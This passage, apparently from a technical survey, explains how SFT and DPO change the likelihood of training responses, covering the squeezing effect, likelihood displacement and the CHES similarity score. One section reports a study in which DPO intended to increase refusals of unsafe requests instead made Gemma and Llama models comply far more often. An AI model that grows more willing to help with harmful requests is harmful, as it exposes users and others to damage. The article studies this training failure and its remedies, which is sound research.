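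"Largely unchanged" describes the shape of a histogram. A shift of 0.05 nats per token would be hard to see there, yet it adds up to 15 nats over a 300-token response. The histogram would also look the same if half of the responses had gained likelihood and half had lost it in a balanced way, because it shows only how many responses fall in each range. Chatterjee and colleagues give no figures for individual responses and no breakdown by source, so short FLAN answers might have gained likelihood while long conversations lost it, or the reverse.

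Training for a single epoch also limits the conclusion. With 64 examples in each batch, training took about 2,300 steps, and each response contributed to only one of them. The learning rate also fell towards zero over the run, so responses near the end had very little effect. In the OLMo 2 experiments described earlier, 32 copies of an arXiv paper had about 31 times the effect of one, so a second or third epoch could plausibly have a much clearer effect. Chatterjee and colleagues trained for longer on two smaller datasets, Alpaca (two epochs) and LIMA (five), but reported likelihoods only for Tülu 2.

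The result does rule out a large jump in per-token likelihood for most responses. An ordinary SFT run can teach a base model to follow instructions while the average per-token likelihood of its training responses stays close to where it started.

### Why the prompts became less likely

Chatterjee and colleagues computed the loss only on the response tokens, as is usual in SFT, so nothing in training kept the prompts' likelihood from changing. The model uses the same parameters to predict prompts and responses, so learning to write like an assistant may make it worse at predicting text written like a user.

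The fall in the prompt's likelihood does not affect the response's gain, but it can hide that gain when researchers score the prompt and response together, as in the *WildTrace* tests of SFT data. If the prompt loses 6 nats and the response gains 4, the combined score falls by 2 nats, even though training raised the response's likelihood as intended.

Chatterjee and colleagues also included the prompts in the loss. They gave prompt tokens one weight and response tokens another, each between 0 and 1, and trained 525 models with different combinations. With the best combination for each model, the prompts became more likely for Llama and Gemma, ending up about as likely per token as the responses. The responses were about as likely as after ordinary SFT, or slightly less likely.

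Benchmark scores still improved. For Llama 3 8B trained on Tülu 2, the average rose from 54.1 with ordinary SFT to 62.7. Across all models and datasets, the average relative improvement was 6.55%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 35 combinations using the same benchmarks they used to report the improvement. Mistral's best combination on Tülu 2 gave the prompts no weight, so better prediction of prompts cannot explain its improvement from 63.7 to 64.7.

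With Tülu 2, models trained on the prompts alone scored higher than the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers. These models had no training signal from any response, so part of SFT's improvement in benchmark scores does not depend on raising the likelihood of the responses in the dataset.

### How training on one response changes another

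In the two-token example, the step acted directly on the logits of a single prediction. Real training changes parameters that the model uses for every prediction, so training on one response changes the likelihood of others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a formula for this. Suppose a model takes one small step on a training example, and we look at its prediction in some other context. Then:

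change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · A · K · G

The formula follows from the chain rule, and its three factors, read from right to left, describe three stages. The training example's loss determines how its logits should change, the parameters carry that change over to the logits in the other context, and softmax turns those logits into probabilities. Ren (2025) develops the idea further in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and calls these factors the prediction gap, similarity and normalisation.

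**G, the prediction gap**, is the model's probabilities for the next token in the training example minus the correct answer. Its entry is p − 1 for the target and the token's own probability for every other token in the vocabulary. These are the amounts from the two-token example with their signs reversed. G shrinks as the model learns the example, so each further step has less effect.

**K, the similarity**, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits in the training example also moves the logits in the other context. It is large when the same parameters affect both predictions in the same way, and close to zero when changing the parameters to adjust one prediction barely affects the other. This similarity depends on how the model computes its predictions and need not match similarity of meaning.

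**A, the normalisation**, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must add up to one, a token becomes more probable only if its logit change exceeds the average change across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

In the two-token example, suppose the target has probability 0.1, so G is −0.9 for the target and 0.9 for the other token. If the context is the training example itself, and each logit responds only to its own entry in G, K has no effect. The formula then gives the target a gain of 1.62η nats, as before, and the other token a loss of 0.18η nats. The target would gain 0.81η nats in a different context with the same probabilities but half the similarity to the training example, and nothing would change in an unrelated context.

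For a whole response, the formula adds up the effects of all its tokens on each token of the other response. It ignores terms of order η², so it describes one small step. It can be applied to thousands of steps only if the similarities keep roughly the same order during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network treated 4s and 9s as similar, so training on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, and the order of the similarities changed little after the first part of training. K takes too much computation to calculate for a language model, so they tracked a lower bound on it instead, which also stayed fairly stable.

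### Several passes over a small dataset

Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each run, they trained on the preferred responses from 5,000 examples of a preference dataset, either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or UltraFeedback. After every 100 examples, they scored several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

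In their main example, the average log-likelihood of the trained responses rose from about −130 to −90 nats within eight epochs. This increase is much easier to see than any change in the Tülu 2 histograms, but the models had trained on the same small dataset eight times.

The other responses followed different paths:

| Response scored after a training prompt | Change in likelihood during SFT |
|---|---|
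| The response the model trained on | rose throughout |
| The preferred response to a different training prompt | rose throughout, but more slowly |
| The rejected response to the same prompt | rose slightly, then fell |
| ChatGPT's rephrasing of the trained response | rose slightly, then fell |
| The preferred response to a prompt outside the training set | rose slightly, then fell |
| An unrelated English sentence | rose slightly, then fell |
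| The trained response with its words shuffled | fell throughout |

In the formula, two opposing effects produce the rise and fall. Training on a response also raises the likelihood of text the model treats as similar, which at first includes any ordinary English. But probabilities over all possible responses must add up to one, so raising the probability of the trained response lowers the total probability of the others. Early in training, the prediction gap is large and the first effect is stronger. As the gap shrinks, the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it. Shuffled words have so little in common with the trained response that their likelihood falls from the start.

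This means a short SFT run can raise the likelihood of rejected responses, even though the model never trained on them. Whether the likelihood of a similar response rises or falls can also depend on when training stops.

When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on preferred responses, rephrasings of those responses lost likelihood more slowly than the answer the model gave before fine-tuning, while rephrasings of rejected responses lost it about as fast as that answer. The pattern reversed when they trained on the rejected responses instead, which supports the explanation.

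Training on text by ChatGPT also raised the likelihood of other text by ChatGPT, even when the two were unrelated in meaning. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the phrases a model uses often make its text identifiable. This would help to explain domain-wide gains in mixtures such as Dolci, where other models wrote many of the responses, because training on some answers by GPT-4.1 should make its other answers more likely too.

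They also suggest that SFT may teach format more than meaning, because rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning usually had a higher likelihood than those that kept the meaning but changed the words. This is weak evidence because the difference could have existed before training, so a higher likelihood doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase from SFT.

Zhang and Wu (2024) offer better evidence on a related point in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They used ChatGPT to write texts that varied in topic, style or factual content, one at a time, and compared the probabilities models gave these texts before and after fine-tuning on text from a particular field. Topic and style accounted for most of the change, and models learned them quickly, mainly at the beginning of a text. Facts accounted for only a small part, and models learned them slowly.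 The training data was specialist text, not instructions and responses, but the result fits the view that SFT mostly affects how an answer begins.

Part of the 40-nat gain was specific to the trained items. Ren and Sutherland also measured likelihoods on a second set of 500 prompts from outside the training data, and the likelihood of the preferred responses to these prompts did not rise in the same way. Of the response types they compared across the two sets, the trained response showed the largest difference. They compared the curves by eye, so they give no figure for how much of the gain was item-specific and how much was domain-wide.

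The language-model experiments are also small. Ren notes that they cover only medium-sized datasets and models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT mixture has more than 400 times as many prompts as these runs used, and *WildTrace* showed that individual training items become much harder to detect as the dataset grows. The direction of the changes probably carries over to full-scale SFT better than their size does.

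### Answers to the wrong question

In the table, the likelihood of a preferred response to a different training prompt kept rising throughout training, even though that response was irrelevant to the question. The likelihood of an equally irrelevant preferred response from outside the training set rose only briefly. The model had trained on the first response, after its own prompt, but not on the second. According to the formula, training on a response after its own prompt also raises its likelihood after other prompts, because the response's own tokens make the two contexts similar.

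Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for some hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A fine-tuned model might answer one question with a phrase or fact from its training answer to another. They connect this to a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that teaching a model new facts through SFT makes it hallucinate more.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured likelihoods and did not count hallucinations. A complete answer to the wrong question can become thousands of times more probable and still be too improbable for the model to ever produce. The model is more likely to make an error by reusing a phrase from a training answer. Once it has begun a sentence the way that answer does, the answer's next few tokens may be probable enough to appear, whatever the question was. Researchers could test this by searching a fine-tuned model's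 false statements for phrases from unrelated training answers, then checking whether those phrases appear less often when the answers are left out of training.

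## Why does preference optimisation often lower the likelihood of the preferred responses?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. For example, if the preferred response's log-likelihood falls by 2 nats and the rejected one's falls by 6, the loss at β = 0.1 still drops from 0.693 to 0.513.

Preference optimisation often lowers the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses even as the preference loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses towards zero.

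A response's log-likelihood cannot rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can therefore keep reducing the loss just by making the rejected response less likely, even if the preferred response becomes less likely too. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes clear that preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher log ratio, would not reveal this drop in the preferred response's likelihood.

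Every DPO step also pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response, so none of this explains why that likelihood falls so often. Researchers have offered three explanations, based on the reference model, the softmax function and the similarity between the two responses.

### A reference model that already fits the preferred responses

Some of DPO's inventors returned to the question a year later. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, argue that developers should expect the fall if they run SFT first. They start from the log ratio averaged over the reference model's own responses, which by definition is:

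average log ratio = −KL(reference || model)

A KL divergence is zero only when two distributions match, so this average drops as soon as the model changes at all. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and DPO changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The first response's log-probability rises by 0.59 nats and the second's falls by 1.61. The reference model produces both equally often, so the average falls by 0.51 nats.

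Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference model then reproduces the distribution of those responses, averaging over them is the same as averaging over its own responses. The preferred responses must therefore have lost likelihood on average by the time DPO has converged.

The argument depends on how well SFT has worked. The identity for the average gain also holds with the reference model in place of the base model:

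average log ratio of preferred responses = KL(preferred || reference) − KL(preferred || model)

If the reference model fits the preferred responses perfectly, the first term is zero and their log-likelihood cannot rise. If SFT left a gap of 10 nats, it could rise by up to 10 nats. In the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the preferred responses and the SFT responses often came from different models, which should leave a gap. The argument therefore does not show that the likelihood of the preferred responses had to fall.

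When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, using SFT and then DPO, the log ratios of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell. When they skipped SFT, the preferred summaries' log ratio stayed above zero. Ren and Sutherland found that the fall was worse the longer SFT had run before DPO. However, Razin and colleagues later observed large falls in base models that had had no SFT. SFT seems to make the fall worse, but it can't be the only cause.

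### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland studied what happens to the other tokens when training pushes one token down. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes a step of size 1 against C, the reverse of an SFT step, directly on the logits. C's logit falls by 0.99, which is one minus its probability, while A's and B's logits rise by their own probabilities, 0.90 and 0.09. After the softmax, A's probability rises to about 0.956, while B's falls to about 0.043 and C's to about 0.002.

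B has lost more than half of its probability, although training did not push against it, because A's logit rose ten times as much as B's and the probabilities have to add up to one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because it squeezes probability into the token that was already most likely.

When other models wrote both responses in a pair, the next token of the preferred response is often like B, plausible but not the top choice of the model being trained.

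The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable. If C had started at 0.41, with A at 0.50 and B at 0.09, the same step against C would have lowered B only to 0.086. In SFT, the push on a token fades as the token becomes more likely. In DPO, the rejected token becomes less likely as training continues, so the push against it grows towards its maximum. Ren argues that this amplifies the squeezing late in training. The weight in DPO's gradient has the opposite effect, because it shrinks for pairs that the model already separates well.

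Ren and Sutherland then ran DPO on the Pythia and Qwen1.5 models from their SFT experiments. All the fixed responses they tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses, the rejected responses and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both. The preferred responses fell more slowly than their rephrasings, and the rejected responses fell faster than theirs. DPO was therefore pushing the preferred and rejected responses in the intended directions, but a broader downward trend outweighed its upward push on the preferred responses.

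To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred responses. In their main example, the total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs, a rise of 50 nats. SFT had raised the log-likelihood of its own training responses by about 40 nats.

The squeezing effect predicts this, but anything else that made the model more confident in its top choices would have the same result. Those choices may not combine into a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing reinforces whatever the model already favoured, which could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference optimisation.

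### Why opposite pushes should raise the preferred token

The example of A, B and C leaves out DPO's push up on the preferred token, which happens at the same time as the push down on the rejected one. If B is the preferred token, the step towards B lowers A's logit by 0.90 and the step against C raises it by 0.90, so A's logit does not change. Overall, B's logit rises by 1 and C's falls by 1, so B's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.213 and the squeezing disappears.

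Razin and colleagues proved that this holds in general for single-token responses if training adjusts only the model's final layer. A language model first turns the text so far into a hidden vector, which is a list of numbers. It then computes each token's logit by multiplying this vector, entry by entry, by a list of weights for that token and adding up the results. If the hidden vector stays fixed and both pushes act at the same position, the preferred token cannot become less likely.

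Real training differs from this in two ways. First, once the two responses differ, the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text. At those positions in the rejected response, training only pushes the tokens' likelihoods down. The model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so each push also affects its predictions in the preferred response, and a long rejected response contributes many pushes.

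| Token | Before | Push C down | Push B up and C down | Push B up once and C down three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.784 | 0.949 |
| B (preferred) | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.213 | 0.051 |
| C (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The last column assumes that the rejected response has three positions with the same hidden vector and probabilities as B's position. The squeezing from the three downward pushes outweighs the single upward push, so B's probability falls.

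The other difference is that training changes the hidden vectors. Suppose one entry in the hidden vector represents how affirmative the answer should be. The weight on this entry is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". We want the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Raising the entry by 1 widens the gap between their logits, because it lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

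| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the preference loss has improved, but most of the lost probability has gone to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues show that changing the hidden vector mainly raises the likelihood of tokens whose weights resemble the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, this subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the preferred answer. Training also adjusts the tokens' weights, which directly makes "No" more likely, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

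### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. They gave models a statement and asked whether the models would say it, with a single-token answer. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
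|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; several forms of "yes" |

These are the largest drops between any two points in training, so they can overstate the change from start to finish. They still rule out several explanations other researchers had proposed, since the fall does not require a small model, a large dataset or long responses. It doesn't require SFT either. When the base version of Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10.

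Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The biggest drop in the table is benign because Llama 3 8B moved probability from "Yes" to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" after a space. The preferred token lost 3.5 nats while the answer stayed the same, so a likelihood comparison that scored only "Yes" would be very misleading.

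The catastrophic cases mostly involved preferred and rejected tokens with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". Some of the damage was temporary, so whether displacement looks benign can depend on when training stops. In OLMo 1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 almost all of the gain had gone to "no" and "No" after a space.

### Similar responses and the CHES score

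For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, add up the hidden vectors at every position in the preferred response, and do the same for the rejected response. Then:

CHES = (preferred sum) · (rejected sum) − (preferred sum) · (preferred sum)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term estimates how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the preferred response's likelihood. The second estimates how much pushing up the preferred response raises that likelihood. A higher score means the preferred response is more likely to lose probability.

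Suppose the preferred sum is (4, 0). If the rejected sum is (0, 4), the two sums are orthogonal and the score is 0 − 16 = −16. If the rejected sum is (3, 1), the score is 12 − 16 = −4. If the rejected response is twice as long and its sum is (6, 2), the score is 24 − 16 = 8.

The CHES score is an approximation. In the exact formula, each pair of positions has its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. CHES sets every coefficient to one because, on average, more than 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined.

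They tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses gained likelihood in the groups with low scores and lost more likelihood as the group's score rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden vectors predicted the change.

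Response length may explain part of this success. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the CHES score. The rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. Comparing CHES with a ranking by length alone would show how much the similarity contributes.

CHES is also directly related to K, the similarity in the one-step formula from the previous section. If training changed only the final layer, K would be the inner product of the two contexts' hidden vectors, which CHES adds up. CHES therefore estimates how strongly training against the rejected response affects the preferred one, and the squeezing effect describes the resulting change. The KL divergence argument concerns the end result of training and gives a limit on how much the preferred responses can gain, whatever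 the mechanism.

Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing effect does not fully explain displacement, because the preferred token's likelihood cannot fall when the hidden vector is fixed. This is true for single-token responses, but Ren and Sutherland trained whole models on long responses, where contexts diverge and hidden vectors change. They acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in that setting. The two explanations are compatible, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a full-scale DPO run.

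### Training a model to refuse and getting the opposite

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues, who used DPO to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, taken from a collection of unsafe requests called SORRY-Bench, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. If only one was, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

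After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Their refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing objective, such as helpfulness, that could account for these drops.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never". It lowers the probability of what refusals have in common, and some of that probability goes to answers that comply. Pairs of refusals and pairs of compliant answers tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The refusal rate dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

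This result is limited to small models, a few hundred prompts and one kind of behaviour. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere, and note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions. They argue that mathematics may be especially vulnerable, since few responses to a problem are correct. But a correct solution can usually be worded in many ways, so probability that leaves one wording can still go to another.

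### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ · log P(preferred)

The constant λ sets the strength of the added SFT term, which always pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up. That likelihood can still fall if the DPO term pushes it down harder. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tried three values of λ for each model and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. With that value, the SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling.

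Filtering the data raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate again. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset may be acceptable when the goal is a single behaviour, but it would be hard to justify for a general-purpose mixture. Razin and colleagues say that filtering still needs testing in that setting.

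It is better still to start with pairs that contrast clearly. The researchers also trained on responses from many different models, using human labels to ensure that every pair had one refusal and one answer that complied. The preferred responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop. However, the learning rate in these runs was a fifth of the rate for the original pairs, which could explain part of the difference.

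Another common suggestion is to sample both responses from the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland argue that this should reduce the squeezing effect, because a model usually gives its own responses fairly high probability, and lowering the probability of a likely token disturbs the other tokens' probabilities less. But the preferred responses still became less likely in the refusal experiment, which used this kind of data. Sampling this way avoids very unlikely rejected responses, but it can produce nearly identical pairs, so it probably works best with a filter that removes them.

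Ren and Sutherland tried to reduce the squeezing by including the rejected responses in SFT before running DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so pushing them down later causes less squeezing. The likelihoods of the other responses did fall more slowly during DPO. The researchers then asked ChatGPT and Claude to compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained in the usual way.

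| DPO epochs | Win rate according to ChatGPT | Win rate according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the other model, as one would expect after training on bad answers. After DPO, it was better, but the two judges disagreed about by how much.

Researchers are still proposing changes to the training method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes that raise the likelihood of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, instead of relying on the gap between the two likelihoods.

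### When a fall is not a failure

Even a perfect solution to the problem DPO is meant to solve can lower the likelihood of preferred responses. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best model's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer, and β is 0.1.

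| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A preferred response only has to be better than the other response in its pair, but the ideal model moves towards the best answers available. If a pair contains a good answer and a poor one, the good answer is preferred, yet it should still lose about half of its probability because the model can give better answers.

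Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that DPO can push a model beyond the preferred responses. They used the number of bold section headings in a response as an artificial measure of quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs where a response with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1. DPO taught the model to write more headings, and the model went far beyond the three in the preferred responses. It very probably gives a response with three headings a lower likelihood than it did before DPO.

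The same approach works for real quality. Geng and colleagues ran DPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as that SFT model, and rejected responses from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average benchmark score rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave 63.0.

Olmo 3 provides a larger test because its developers used the same preferred responses for both SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo 3 Think, the model that writes out its reasoning, that had already been through SFT. Qwen3 32B generated the preferred responses, and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones.

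| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the original SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Additional SFT, which directly trains the model to make the preferred responses more likely, lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO on the pairs raised seven scores and lowered three, including instruction following. The useful information was in the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses.

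Ettinger and colleagues suspect the reason for that result is that Qwen3 32B's responses were weaker than the data Olmo 3 had already trained on, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model that was learning from it. The comparison uses benchmark scores, not likelihoods, so it is only indirect evidence about displacement. But it shows that raising the likelihood of the preferred responses was the wrong goal for this model, so a fall during DPO would not by itself have been a bad sign.

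Later work on reasoning models is consistent with this. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used progressively stronger models to write the preferred responses. The trained model's performance hardly changed in maths, the subject of the training data, but improved steadily in science and coding.

Sometimes the likelihood of the preferred responses falls and the model also gets worse. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with the larger model's response always preferred. Only two datasets made the model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, and the likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during training.

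Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than anything the 8-billion-parameter model could write, so lowering the likelihood of the rejected one taught it to avoid good behaviour. The pairs may also have been too similar, as in the refusal experiment, but nobody has reported their CHES scores. The Olmo 3 pairs carried less risk of teaching the model to avoid good behaviour, because Qwen3 0.6B averaged only 35.1 on the benchmarks, half the score of the model in training, and its responses contained much less good behaviour to avoid.

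## Why can a post-trained model predict instruction data worse than its base model?

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether post-trained models predict text better than their base models. It compared preference-trained models with their base models on nine collections of text. The preference-trained models were consistently worse, even on collections of instructions and chats, where one would expect their practice at answering questions to help.

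### The nine collections

The preference-trained models were Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, both built on Llama 2, and a version of OLMo, the Allen Institute's first open model.

| Kind of text | Collections |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | Wikipedia, C4 (web pages), arXiv papers |
| Text written after the models' release | BBC news, arXiv papers |
| Instruction data | Humpback |
| Chat | Open Assistant, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data |

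Unsurprisingly, a chat model predicts Wikipedia less well than its base model, but the last two rows are harder to explain. Li and colleagues plot the increases in perplexity but don't give their sizes in the text, so the result mainly shows that perplexity rises, not by how much.

They then trained every model, base and preference-trained, on the training portion of each collection. If preference training had only masked the base model's predictive ability with a new output style, this extra training might have restored it. The preference-trained models still predicted worse than the base models, including on the instruction and chat data. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the lost ability isn't trivial, since longer training might still close the gap.

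Overconfidence alone could also raise perplexity. A model might rank the possible next words as well as before but put too much probability on its first choice. To check this, the researchers used the Shannon game, which measures how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one, not how much probability it gives each word. They tested Llama 2 on the final words of short narrative passages.

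| Llama 2 model | First guess correct | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B Chat | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The rankings of possible next tokens also got worse, so overconfidence is not the whole explanation. In the larger model, the first guess was almost as good as before, and most of the decline was in the lower-ranked guesses.

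Li and colleagues describe the instruction and chat data as distributions that the models were trained to imitate, which is clearly true only of Tülu 2 and the Open Assistant conversations. Those conversations were one of many sources in Tülu 2's SFT mixture of 326,154 examples, about 100,000 of which came from FLAN, according to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). Li and colleagues do not say which of the nine collections Llama 2 Chat and OLMo had trained on, or whether they scored only the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, which consists of preference pairs. A lower likelihood for the rejected responses would be a sign that training had worked.

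### Two good phrasings

A model can get much better at answering questions while getting worse at predicting the answers people write. Suppose people answer a question with one of two equally good phrasings, each half the time.

| Response | People | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Second phrasing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
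| Average log-likelihood of people's answers | – | −1.39 | −1.97 |

The base model fails to answer half the time, while the post-trained model always gives a good answer. Yet post-training lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats. It raises the log-likelihood of answers with the first phrasing by 1.37 nats but lowers that of answers with the second by 2.53. The decrease is larger than the increase because the logarithm drops steeply as a probability approaches zero.

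Post-training has moved probability from useless continuations to good answers, which would have improved the model's predictions by 0.69 nats if it had split that probability evenly between the two phrasings. But it has also favoured one phrasing over the other, which worsened the predictions by 1.27 nats. The net effect depends on how strongly the model favours one phrasing. With a split of 0.90 to 0.10, the post-trained model would still predict people's answers better than the base model, and at about 0.93 to 0.07 the two models would predict them equally well.

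The second effect can add up more in a long response, because a model mostly decides to answer the question once, near the beginning, but chooses between wordings throughout. Suppose there are ten later points where people split evenly between two wordings and the base model does too, while the post-trained model splits 0.90 to 0.10. The post-trained model's log-probability would be lower by an average of 0.51 nats at each point, or 5.1 nats in total. This would more than offset the 1.95 nats gained in the capital of France example.

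SFT on people's answers would discourage this. SFT averages its loss over the answers in the data, so the loss rises if the model neglects either phrasing and is lowest when each has a probability of 0.50. Reinforcement learning averages reward over the answers the model itself writes. If both phrasings get a reward of 1, the average reward is 1 whether the model splits them 0.50 to 0.50 or 0.98 to 0.02, so dropping a phrasing doesn't lower the average reward.

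Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would preserve the even split if rewards were equal. But a small difference in reward can upset it. In the solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, the ratio of two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(reward difference/β). With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.39 turns an even split into 49 to 1. Training with a reward model that scores one style slightly higher could therefore almost eliminate the other. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think has no such penalty.

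Li and colleagues found direct signs of this concentration. When preference-trained models continued their own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a preference-trained model's answers to the same prompt. The repeated passages often came in the same order.

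They argue that sticking to familiar passages is useful because a model writing several hundred words towards a goal needs to predict what it will write later, and familiar passages make that easier. They therefore suspect a basic trade-off between acting well and predicting arbitrary text, at least for a model of fixed size. However, on text written by people, the preference-trained models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A model can be certain about its own text without being equally certain about other writers' text, so the argument explains why concentration is useful but doesn't show that worse prediction is unavoidable.

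### Which stage narrows the model

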